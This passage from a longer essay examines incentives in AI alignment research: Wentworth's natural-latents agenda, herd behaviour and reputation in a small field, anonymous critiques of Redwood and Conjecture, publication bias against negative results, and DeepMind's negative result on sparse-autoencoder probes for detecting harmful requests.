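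A group's continued optimism is weaker evidence than any of these. Redwood, for example, stayed hopeful about adversarial training after its candid correction. If a group wrote down a stopping rule beforehand, readers could check whether the group followed it.

### John Wentworth's yearly plan

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has published posts about his research strategy under the title "The Plan" since 2021. They make a useful case because he returns to the same agenda and says what has changed. In John Wentworth (2025), *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the route to alignment is:

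1. Resolve basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that researchers can reliably interpret what happens inside an AI.
2. Look through the AI's internal concepts for a good target.
3. "Retarget the Search", which means redirecting the AI's general problem-solving ability at that target.

These are the same steps as in the December 2023 version, and Wentworth says the plan has changed little over the past few years. The milestone within the first step did change. His work in 2023 and 2024 focused mostly on natural latents, a mathematical account of why different minds might arrive at the same concepts.

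His standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their motion, until almost the only useful information left is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarise the gas in those terms. A natural latent is a summary that meets two conditions:

- **Redundancy:** an observer can recover it from many separate parts of the system. For instance, different small regions of the gas give roughly the same estimate of its energy.
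- **Mediation:** once an observer knows it, the separate parts reveal nothing more about one another. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a summary Λ, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

In 2025, Wentworth shifted his main focus to finding what he calls the next foothold, though he doesn't know what it will look like. He gives technical reasons for the shift. Natural latents can identify which variables belong in a high-level law but reveal little about the law itself. They also don't explain how best to represent the information, how to generate a realistic small-scale state from a large-scale summary, or how a neural network stores the structure of its environment. He describes that last question as wide open.

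The timelines are harder to follow. Wentworth doesn't date the next foothold or any later step, or say when he expects dangerous AI to arrive. One commenter asked how his timelines had changed since the previous year. Another thought he had made little progress given how close he had sounded in the 2024 update, which the commenter took to assume about ten years. Wentworth says that if time is short, he would hand some work to AI, but that he would stay focused on theory until very late because people need enough understanding to tell real progress from convincing nonsense. He doesn't state any result or date that would make him give up the plan.

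How much should four years without a finished theory count against it? Suppose that in 2021 a reader gave the plan a 20% chance of being sound, and thought a sound plan was equally likely to succeed in any of the next ten years. Considering only the lack of success by 2025, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 13%

That drop is modest, and a reader impressed by natural latents could reasonably think they offset it. The unchanged plan is therefore weak evidence of sunk-cost reasoning.

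Wentworth's argument at least has the right form for the new-team test, because it doesn't appeal to the years he has already spent. He claims that anyone pursuing a wide range of alignment plans will get stuck on natural abstraction, so a newcomer should want to work on it too. He also says one could reasonably argue that natural latents are the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far.

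Because the mathematics is public, other researchers have in effect inherited it, and some of them wouldn't choose the agenda. One commenter, who had spent several months studying language, thought Wentworth was building a general theory from too few examples. This commenter would rather study particular words in detail first, but admitted to not having followed the research closely since summer 2024. Another compared a formula for good concepts to a formula for a strong economy, and guessed that 10,000 people had each contributed at least as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts, but still thought Wentworth was very likely in the top ten for publicly displayed understanding of alignment. A third was more encouraging and offered ideas about the open problem of why engineers draw so many systems as boxes joined by wires.

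These commenters are also self-selected, and critics may be more likely to write than people who agree. Still, they disagree with Wentworth about whether natural latents are a large step or a small one, and that disagreement has little to do with past investment. He usually posts around the end of December, so readers can soon check which of his listed open problems he has solved, which he has dropped, and whether he explains why.

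## What does a small research community reward and punish?

Several of John Wentworth's readers publicly told him they doubted his agenda. Such criticism takes more courage if the person you're criticising may later review your grant application or interview you for a job. This could easily happen in alignment, because funders, employers, reviewers and friends are often the same people.

### One reputation for everything

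A Larch researcher who finds a flaw in a better-known group's results may mention it privately, or not at all. Alignment is a small field, and someone in that group might advise her funder, share a house with her colleague and run the training programme she wants to teach on. In a large field, strangers would probably decide on her next paper, grant and job, and few of them would know whom she had annoyed. But the closeness of the alignment community also gives Larch a reason not to exaggerate its own results, because the people who would notice are the ones who hire and recommend researchers.

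Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* uses METR as an example of this overlap. METR began as a project of ARC, whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Several METR researchers came from frontier AI companies. Others came from Coefficient Giving and similar organisations with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The movement's donors dominate AI safety funding. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

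Reputation matters more in alignment research because the field relies less on formal review. Many researchers post papers on preprint servers or write for the online forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also unpaid and often poor, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews. A forum post can attract knowledgeable public criticism within days.

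A progress report's critics mostly share its author's assumptions already. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Researchers outside academia told David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, that one reason they avoided conventional venues was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering their methods. A progress report may therefore never reach readers who know that someone tried the same thing years earlier.

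### Why private doubts stay private

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explain why a sensible manager might copy someone else's investment against their own judgement. In their model, some managers are able and others aren't, but nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Able managers receive real information about an investment and so tend to agree, while the others receive only noise. Employers judge managers both by whether the investment paid off and by whether they agreed with other managers. A manager who fails alone looks incompetent, but managers who fail together can share the blame, because able people might all have had the same bad luck.

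The same reasoning applies to two researchers who comment in turn on a fashionable agenda. Suppose that half of all researchers are able and that the agenda has a 50% chance of being sound. Able researchers all form the same private impression, which is right 80% of the time, while the others might as well toss a coin. If both researchers report their impressions honestly, then once the truth is known, readers should rate the second one as follows:

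| Outcome | Chance that the second researcher is able |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 65% |
| The second was right and the first was wrong | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| The second was wrong and the first was right | 13% |

Now suppose the first researcher has praised the agenda and the second privately doubts it. The two impressions cancel out, so the second researcher still thinks the agenda has a 50% chance of being sound. Honest dissent would lead to an average rating of 33%, and agreement to 56% if readers took it at face value. If readers realised that the second researcher would agree regardless, they would learn nothing from the agreement and leave the rating at 50%, which is still better than 33%. The second researcher therefore doesn't report the doubt, and a third and a fourth in the same position wouldn't either.

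If researchers endorse a fashionable agenda because others have, their endorsements are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a reader gives an agenda a 20% chance of being sound, and an honest endorsement is twice as likely if the agenda is sound as if it is not. Five independent endorsements would raise the chance to 89%. If four of the five people merely followed the first, it should rise only to 33%. We might also expect a group that joins the agenda late to describe weak results as consistent with everyone else's, and opinion could change quickly once a respected group admits to doubts.

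Mechanistic interpretability may be a case of this. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who have worked on the subject, joked about why it is popular: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on the subject, according to Transformer.

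This doesn't show that anyone suppressed a doubt. Researchers may have chosen interpretability because it looked promising, and Hendrycks criticised it openly. The model also depends on readers expecting able people to agree. On a forum where readers admire original disagreement, a researcher might gain more by attacking a popular agenda than by praising it, at least if the agenda's leaders don't control the researcher's next grant.

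### Two critics who withheld their names

In 2023, two people writing under a shared pseudonym published long critiques of Redwood and Conjecture. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other had no technical background. They said that signing their names would be professionally unwise.

They estimated that Redwood had received about $21 million, a third of it for running a shared office, and found its research output underwhelming for the money. They wrote that the failure of the injury classifier project was unsurprising after almost a decade of similar failures by other researchers. Their main criticism of Redwood's reporting was that it had never written up much of its work. They estimated that a write-up takes perhaps 10–20% of a project's time, but Redwood had little need to impress outside evaluators. Many staff of its main funder, Open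 Philanthropy, worked in the office that Redwood ran, and one of the funder's chief executives sat on Redwood's board.

If the critics were right about this, a close relationship with a funder can make public reports worse even if no one exaggerates. Open Philanthropy could learn about Redwood's failures in private conversation, while job candidates and small donors had to rely on what Redwood published.

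Redwood's chief executive replied that he disagreed with parts of the critique but shared many of its concerns, and that output had been too low largely because of weak organisation and management. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected that any ambitious project looks doomed after it has failed, and said people had predicted failure for many of his own most successful projects. Another reader was surprised that the chief executive hadn't responded to the points about conflicts of interest, the shortage of senior researchers, and poor communication with the wider machine learning community.

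The critique of Conjecture was harsher. The critics thought all of Conjecture's research combined would fall short of a workshop paper, one of the less demanding kinds of academic publication. They complained that its posts didn't say how confident the researchers were in their hypotheses and that the evidence appeared cherry-picked. They also accused Conjecture of pitching a more product-focused plan to investors than to alignment funders, but gave few details because their sources wanted confidentiality. A commenter who had spoken to current and former staff had heard that the investors knew about Conjecture's safety aims.

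Conjecture's leaders called the critique "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly. They thought disagreements about strategy had turned into attacks on their reputation. They offered to debate anyone and proposed that every AI organisation answer a questionnaire about its plans. The critics softened the tone and removed two details but kept their main claims.

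Readers also argued about how much evidence a critic needs. One thought that advice not to work at Conjecture required an extremely high standard of proof. Another replied that nobody would object if someone publicly recommended Conjecture without giving reasons. The first reader came to think that criticism shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than praise. When criticism is held to a higher standard, outsiders see more praise and less criticism than researchers express in private.

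*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to the critiques, called on the critics to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The request was reasonable because an employee of a rival group might have a motive to exaggerate. But readers could check that Redwood had only two conference papers without knowing who the critics were. They had to trust the critics mainly on claims from confidential sources, so anonymity did the most damage there.

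Anonymity didn't spare the critics much discomfort either. In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception*, the non-technical critic took the negative comments hard and suspected that people would have written more kindly to a named author. Anonymity had helped the critics care less about status, but it also meant that nobody could give them credit. The critique had taken many weekends, and they struggled to recruit others for unpaid, anonymous work that might provoke a backlash. They had planned to write about Anthropic next, and a reader later regretted that the series hadn't continued.

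The two critics' anonymity shows that they feared consequences, but not whether they would have faced any. In the comments on the Redwood critique, Steinhardt wrote under his own name that Open Philanthropy was biased against academics and had failed to fund some excellent ones. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied courteously and admitted that the organization should have contacted some of them sooner. But Steinhardt had a university post and his own lab. Someone whose salary depends on a one-year grant might not want to criticize a funder by name.

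### What does admitting a mistake cost?

The reputational harm from admitting one's own mistakes is easier to study, and in other sciences it seems smaller than people expect. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) surveyed 281 published scientists about hypothetical cases in which other researchers failed to replicate a finding. The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would damage their reputations. They also thought better of a researcher who admitted to being wrong than of one who didn't.

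*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin, Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier papers of scientists who had retracted an article with closely matched papers by others. After the retraction, the earlier papers received an average of 6.9% fewer citations a year than the matched papers. This loss disappeared when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

Both results have limits. What people say about a hypothetical colleague may differ from how they treat a real one who is competing for a job. Scientists who report their own errors tend to have made honest mistakes, while some of the other retractions involved misconduct, so candour may not explain the whole difference. A retraction also usually concerns one paper, whereas a small group that admits its central hypothesis has failed may be giving up its reason to exist.

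Two alignment groups that admitted mistakes were praised for it, but critics also used their admissions against them. Researchers thanked Redwood for correcting its first account of the injury classifier, but the pseudonymous critics quoted the correction as evidence that the project had failed and argued that Redwood should have foreseen the failure. Commenters praised Conjecture for judging its first eight months harshly. The critics also gave it credit for acknowledging mistakes, but used its retrospective as a guide to which work to attack.

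Conjecture's chief executive had a similar experience with a much older admission. As a student in 2019, he claimed to have replicated GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and later explained publicly why the claim was wrong. Four years later, the critics cited the episode as a sign of carelessness. Conjecture complained that he had already admitted the mistake, and the critics revised the passage to make this clearer. But admitting mistakes also helped Conjecture, since its leaders could respond to criticism of their research as weak by saying they had already said so themselves.

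A group that publishes a candid report gives critics more to quote than one that admits nothing, and they can quote it for years. Candour could still be the better policy, because Redwood and Conjecture might have looked much worse if outsiders had discovered the problems, but these two cases don't show whether it is.

Kind comments also don't show what happened to grants and hiring. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood a second grant of about $10 million in 2022, the year of the correction, but it knew Redwood well enough to learn how the project had gone without a blog post. According to the critics, Conjecture raised much less from alignment funders than it had asked for. But Conjecture was already struggling with them before it published its retrospective, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of the field, collapsed the same month. A better test would compare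 renewal rates for groups that reported failures with those for similar groups that didn't. Funders have the records to do this, but none seems to have published such a comparison.

### When readers admire modesty

A community that admires candour gives groups a reason to display it. Suppose Larch opens its annual update with three mistakes: it hired too slowly, missed a conference deadline and wrote its blog posts in a hurry. The mistakes are all real, but none would put off a donor. If Larch then leaves out the four models on which its detector failed, readers may be less likely to notice, because admitting the other mistakes has made it seem open.

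One test of an admission is whether it would change anyone's decision. A donor might well have stopped giving to MIRI after reading that its main research had largely failed, but few donors would leave Larch over a missed deadline. Conjecture's retrospective clearly passes this test, but a serious admission can still be incomplete. The pseudonymous critics thought Conjecture had overlooked a lack of rigour in its research. They also disputed its claim to have spent too much effort on polish and legibility, because they found many of the posts hard to follow. If they were right, Conjecture was sincere about its poor results but mistaken about the cause.

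A report can also be too gloomy. Because readers respect groups with high standards, Larch might report "no progress on alignment" even though it has learned that its detector works on two models, but only on lies that the researchers requested. Another group might then waste six months finding out the same thing. If every group calls its progress negligible, the word becomes as uninformative as "promising", and readers can't tell a useful partial result from a wasted year. A report's gloom may also depend more on the group's finances than on its research, since a group with three years of funding risks less by sounding gloomy.

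### Ngo's case for holding people to account

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the community is far too reluctant to punish. His *What just happened?* (2026) argues that alignment researchers did much to accelerate AI development while telling themselves and others that they were making it safer. He writes that it is easy to find a scenario in which almost any project helps, and that people with jobs and prestige at stake will choose the scenario that suits them. He blames the community's failure to stop this on "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a norm of always assuming good faith.

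His most concrete evidence comes from his own behaviour. While rereading an old post that criticised the community's silence about AI companies, he was horrified to find that he had voted strongly against it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

Ngo wants individuals to demand honest public discussion of what went wrong, and to use the answers to decide whom they work for and fund. He doesn't want a tribunal, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough to run one. He also wants researchers to state the beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it if those beliefs turn out to be false. He would rather individuals did this than organisations, because group statements tend to leave nobody responsible. By that standard, most annual updates are a poor way to hold anyone accountable, since they are written on behalf of a whole team.

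Ngo's argument is mainly about people at large AI companies, not small groups that overstate a result. It also relies heavily on judgements about motives, which are hard to check. He publicly accused Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, of being unwilling to hold back an influential paper, then withdrew the claim after other people supplied more evidence. The norm of assuming good faith exists partly to prevent such mistakes, although public discussion did correct this one.

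Some replies accepted much of his diagnosis but doubted his remedy. A researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague wrote that the community gives almost no credit for restraint. At a retreat in early 2023, the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. It published none of them and worked on theory instead. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has improved since 2026.

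The same researcher pointed out that the people Ngo praises for integrity often became influential by first doing what he warns against. Daniel Kokotajlo won wide respect for leaving OpenAI and speaking out about its risks, but if he had refused to join, he might never have attracted notice. Ngo accepted that the money and prestige he gained from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of his advice. He still thinks a small community that gives credit for restraint would achieve more in the long run.

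Another reader objected that it's hardly a sacrifice to turn down well-paid work that might get everyone killed. The Prague researcher answered that few people knowingly accept such work, because their beliefs usually change until the rewarding option seems harmless or even helpful. If that's right, punishing liars won't make progress reports much more accurate, because many people who mislead readers will believe what they write.

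The leader of an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems objected for a different reason, arguing that restricting which questions researchers may ask is the opposite of good science. But this critic also said that a more detailed argument from Ngo might be a reason to change careers. This response was more open than one would expect if nobody in the field could bear public criticism, though Ngo had already left the companies he was criticising.

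Restraint in publishing would be hard to reward even if everyone wanted to reward it. Ngo praises MIRI for keeping its research private out of concern that publishing it might advance AI capabilities, but the policy left donors unable to tell whether there was anything worth hiding. One commenter remarked that anybody can claim credit for things they haven't done. Another suggested that researchers publish a hash of each dangerous idea, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it but lets them prove later what they had written. A third had considered this and decided that writing up an idea well enough to prove its value would take too much work.

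## Why are so few negative results published?

Fear for their reputations is only one reason researchers leave failed projects unpublished. In other sciences, even researchers with secure jobs leave many failures unpublished. Outsiders can't easily measure how many failures go unpublished, because they never hear about those studies.

### What happened to 221 experiments

Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, an American programme, keeps a public archive of the experiments it has run, which makes it possible to count those that were never published. Researchers propose survey experiments on representative samples of American adults, and reviewers choose the best. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 of these experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments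 for which they had found none.

The data supported all or most of the hypotheses in 41% of the experiments (strong results) and few or none in 22% (nulls). The rest had mixed results. Researchers published about 60% of the strong results but only 20% of the nulls, and they never wrote up 65% of the nulls. As a result, nulls made up less than 10% of the published articles. Small samples don't explain the nulls, since the programme required every experiment to have enough participants.

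Most of the unpublished null results were never written up. Researchers wrote up 35% of their null results and published 20%, so about 57% of those written up were published. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up, and about 63% of those written up were published. Franco and colleagues found no significant difference between these two publication rates. This doesn't rule out bias by journals, because researchers may have written up only their most interesting null results.

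Some researchers also left null results unwritten because they expected nobody to publish them. Of 26 who explained their decision in detail, 15 gave this reason and nine had given other projects priority. The other two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

Evidence from published papers alone is less certain. In *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012), Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers that reported testing a hypothesis. The share that supported the hypothesis rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. Fanelli thought researchers might be taking fewer risks, becoming less objective, or both.

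*A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* (De Winter and Dodou, 2015) pointed out that Fanelli had classified the papers himself, knowing each one's discipline. The average share of positive results was also similar across fields, at 78.3% in the physical sciences, 80.1% in the biological sciences and 81.5% in the social sciences. The paper's own search of abstracts up to 2013 gave conflicting evidence. Results just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance had increased faster than results just outside it, but "p > 0.05", which marks a non-significant result, had increased faster than "p < 0.05".

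### Is there a count for AI research?

Most papers that introduce a machine learning method try to show that it outperforms existing ones. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) defines a negative result as a failure to show this, which includes uninformative nulls. Karl and colleagues think it is easier to publish failures of an established method than of one's own new method. In 1994, for example, Bengio and colleagues explained why recurrent networks were hard to train, and other researchers used the explanation to design a better network. Larch invented its detector, so the detector's failures would be harder to publish than those of an established method.

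*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles about using machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids. In 93% of the articles, researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, meaning a poor rival method. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses.

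Nobody seems to have counted unpublished negative results in alignment research. The nearest attempt is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which sets out a plan to check at least 30 alignment papers for five reporting practices. In a pilot, one person checked ten papers and estimated that at most 27.8% of alignment papers follow a particular practice, which is exactly the limit the standard formula gives when none of the ten papers follows it. Even the full survey would sample only published papers, so it couldn't show how many negative results go unpublished. Counting those would require a list of projects made before their results were known, such as a funder's grant records.

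### Time, credit and secrecy

Writing takes time that a small group could spend on its next project. The pseudonymous critics of Redwood guessed that a write-up takes 10–20% of a project's time. If Larch split its $600,000 evenly between five projects, each cost $120,000. Writing up the three failures would then cost $36,000 to $72,000, or three to six weeks of work for the whole team.

A failure may also take longer to write up than a success. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls and more careful reasoning than a small improvement does. Readers will want to know whether the experiment failed only because the researchers made a mistake.

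Researchers get little credit for this extra work. *Reproducibility* (2025) says AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and attributes this to rejections, the time required and the lack of citations. Reviewers also turn down important successes. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) notes that a leading conference rejected knowledge distillation, now a common way to train a small model from a large one. Researchers with negative results could reasonably expect even more difficulty getting published.

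Some outlets solicit negative results. An initiative called I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) has run workshops on them for years, and some of the papers appear in PMLR's *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025). The latest workshop, listed in ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026), was held at a major machine learning conference in April. ICBINB's call for papers named alignment as a topic. But a workshop paper usually counts for less than a main conference paper, and other outlets have faded. Karl and colleagues mention an online journal of negative results with little recent activity and a special issue that nobody followed up.

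The workshops also expect more from authors than they used to. In 2020, ICBINB preferred but didn't require papers to explain why a method had failed. For 2026, it asked full papers to investigate the cause, though two-page papers could leave this out. The stricter rule produces more useful papers, but it also means that publishing each failure takes more work.

Alignment researchers can post a failure on LessWrong without asking a reviewer, so a shortage of outlets explains less in their field. Some of them, however, aren't free to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects evidence that large AI companies keep some safety research private. Most of it is testimony:

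- Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work was unpublished.
- Leo Gao of OpenAI said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk. He added that he might be better than average at ignoring pressure.
- Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks.
- A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution.
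- The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.
- A senior Anthropic researcher said staff were generally very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

The essay's explanation for this secrecy is mostly conjecture. Its author suggests that companies might hold back safety research to look like the only safe company, to get ahead of future regulation, or to avoid criticism for not using an expensive safety technique. The best support comes from another industry, in interviews where staff at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The author is much less confident about the motives than about the secrecy itself, and thinks lack of time and the small size of many advances may explain most unpublished work.

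The testimony covers successes as well as failures, so it doesn't show that companies hide failures in particular. The former policy researcher's remark comes closest to showing this, because a negative result is often a problem without a solution. Small nonprofits have fewer commercial secrets, but they may still withhold work they consider dangerous, as MIRI did.

### What makes a failure informative?

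Researchers may also leave out a failure because they don't know what it means. Each of Larch's three failed projects, for example, only halved the odds that its agenda was sound, so a single failure would lower a reader's estimate from 20% to 11%.

Suppose Larch designs a better test, which a sound agenda would fail only 5% of the time and an unsound one still 80% of the time. A failure is now 16 times as likely if the agenda is unsound, and it would lower the same reader's estimate that the agenda is sound from 20% to 1.5%. To make a failure this informative, Larch has to rule out causes other than an unsound agenda.

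One of these is a test with too little power, meaning it is too small to have a good chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose Larch tests its detector on pairs of statements, one true and one a lie, and the detector has to pick out the lie. A detector that is right 70% of the time would be useful. With 20 pairs, it needs 15 correct answers to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level, and it will get that many only 42% of the time. With 100 pairs, it needs 59 and will get that many more than 99% of the time. Failure on 20 pairs would therefore be only weak evidence against the detector.

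Broken software could also explain the detector's failures. Larch can check for this with a positive control, a case where the right answer is known to be yes. It could train a small model to mark its lies in an obvious way and see whether the detector finds the mark. If the detector misses it, its failures on other models probably don't mean much.

The task may also be impossible with the available data. A strong baseline helps rule this out, because if a simple, well-built alternative succeeds, the task can't be the problem. It also stops researchers from mistaking a failure for a success, as the fluid researchers may have done.

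Finally, the researchers have to do the work competently. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), for example, researchers tested a deepfake detector with extra components that analyse the frequencies in an image. The detector performed poorly as originally specified, but the deficit disappeared when they changed the whole training recipe. When they matched the training across the versions they were comparing, the extra components brought no detectable gain. If they had stopped at the poor performance, they would have blamed the design for a fault in the training.

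Critics of negative results often point out that bad tuning or faulty code can make a good method fail. Karl and colleagues reply that careless work can produce false successes just as easily, and that reviewers should demand the same care for positive and negative results. They do think clear, open code matters even more for negative results, especially surprising ones. The null result from Redwood's classifier project was uninformative partly because the team's own choices could explain it.

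### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a negative result that comes close to meeting these conditions. It concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for studying language models. An SAE is a separate network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept the model uses.

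Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they had put a lot of their energy into SAEs, like much of their field. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious safety goals later, they should be useful for something now. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests:

1. The team collected harmful and harmless requests, 4,046 of them for training. They added jailbreaks, wording that tricks a model into complying, to some of the harmful ones. They also made some innocent requests look dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained.
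2. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters. They trained other probes on SAE features alone.
3. They tested the probes on 3,850 requests from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

The team expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The scores below give the probability that a probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

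| Probe | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's full activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Couldn't fit even the training data | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity | About 0.002 lower than on the full activity | 0.048 lower |

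The near-perfect linear probe was a strong baseline, and it showed that the information about harmful intent was present. The last row suggests that the SAE lost some of that information.

The team also tried to give SAEs a fair chance. Their original SAEs hadn't learned from the model's own chat replies, so they trained new ones on chats and fine-tuned the old ones. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. They acknowledged that the comparison favoured the linear probe in one way, because it benefited from a discovery made with an SAE. Using SAE features, they had found that only the harmless training data contained questions, an accidental clue that could have misled any probe, and they removed such clues before the comparison.

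They then stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs and turned to other work, including the study of models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. They kept SAEs as a tool and said others should keep working on them, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them. This test alone wouldn't have made them change direction. Other researchers had reported similarly disappointing results, though a team at Anthropic had found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse.

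Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide some of the supporting evidence in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, where SAEs had looked promising. They had also published a preliminary post that was too optimistic, and they corrected it within months in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, telling readers that their results were now "substantially more negative". Their work isn't fully independent confirmation, because two of DeepMind's researchers worked on both projects.

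### What did DeepMind's failure show?

Researchers disagreed about how much to conclude from the test. Sam Marks, who also works on interpretability, argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe cope with unfamiliar requests. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about SAEs. He still valued the result but thought the team had chosen a task where interpretability was not very likely to help.

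Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that he based his view on several failed applications and known defects in SAEs as well as this test. He admitted that his team disagreed about how much weight the test deserved. But he thought the size of the gap was a bad sign, because an SAE that had found the right concepts should at least have come close. Marks later accepted that people who had expected SAEs to describe a model's concepts completely and accurately should probably change their minds a good deal.

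Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because the researchers had trained a probe to find a human concept they had chosen, while an SAE is meant to find whatever concepts the model uses. The model's version of "harmful intent" might differ slightly from the one in the datasets. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request.

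Smith and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They listed several possible causes and guessed that more than one contributed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, or their SAEs might have missed the relevant ones. In hindsight, they weren't sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. Their result is therefore good evidence that these SAEs weren't the best tool for this task, but much weaker evidence about what was wrong with them. Because the team published the details, Marks and others could argue about which conclusion was justified.

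### Does a secure salary make candour cheaper?

DeepMind's researchers didn't need a new grant to keep their jobs, and they had other projects to move to. They also saved time by posting a collection of research notes that they didn't think would make a good paper. A LessWrong moderator selected the post for wider promotion, partly because it reported negative results.

Publishing the same result would have been riskier for a nonprofit whose only agenda was SAEs. Suppose a frank account of Larch's failures lowered its chance of a $600,000 renewal by five percentage points. Larch would lose $30,000 on average, plus the time spent writing. It also can't easily move its staff to another agenda, because its funder may have backed the detector rather than the team.

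Competition may also discourage groups from publishing negative results. Karl and colleagues cite a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which publishing these results benefits researchers and society, as long as competition isn't too fierce. If several small groups want the same grant, each may worry that publishing a failure will save its rivals months of work. DeepMind's team faced competition too, but it was less likely than a small group to close if a rival got ahead.

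A secure salary doesn't make every failure easy to publish. Each kind of organisation may find it hardest to publish the failures that threaten its income. According to former staff quoted by the *Financial Times*, DeepMind had become cautious about papers that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad. SAEs were a research tool that many organisations used, so reporting their weaknesses was unlikely to harm Google's sales. A nonprofit, which has no product to protect, might find it easier to publish an unflattering test of Gemini.

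The comparison so far rests on very few cases. Redwood, a nonprofit, published a candid correction, and nobody outside DeepMind knows how many failures it has not published.

### Would anyone read a list of failures?

Most failed projects probably don't deserve a paper. Karl and colleagues themselves see little point in publishing a new method's failure if everyone could have predicted it. A researcher who had to read fifty accounts of badly tuned detectors would learn little and might miss the important one.

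But a group can report a failure without writing a paper about it. Larch could add a line to its annual update: "May and June: tried the detector on a seventh model. No better than guessing. Two people, six weeks, cause unknown." This would take a few minutes instead of a week or two. Some researchers already do something similar. Karl and colleagues point to an influential 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi that includes a short section on changes that didn't work.

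These entries would show how many attempts a group had made. Three more entries would lower a reader's opinion of Larch's agenda, but a group whose only two attempts had both worked would look better with a complete list. Groups with good records would therefore have a reason to publish one.

In *Improving Research Transparency and Efficiency through Mandatory Publication of Study Results*, Ellis (2025) proposes something similar for US federal grants. Every grantee would have to publish a journal article or publicly disclose the hypothesis, methods and results to the funder. The disclosure would be longer than one line but much shorter than a paper, and it would cover failures that no journal accepted.

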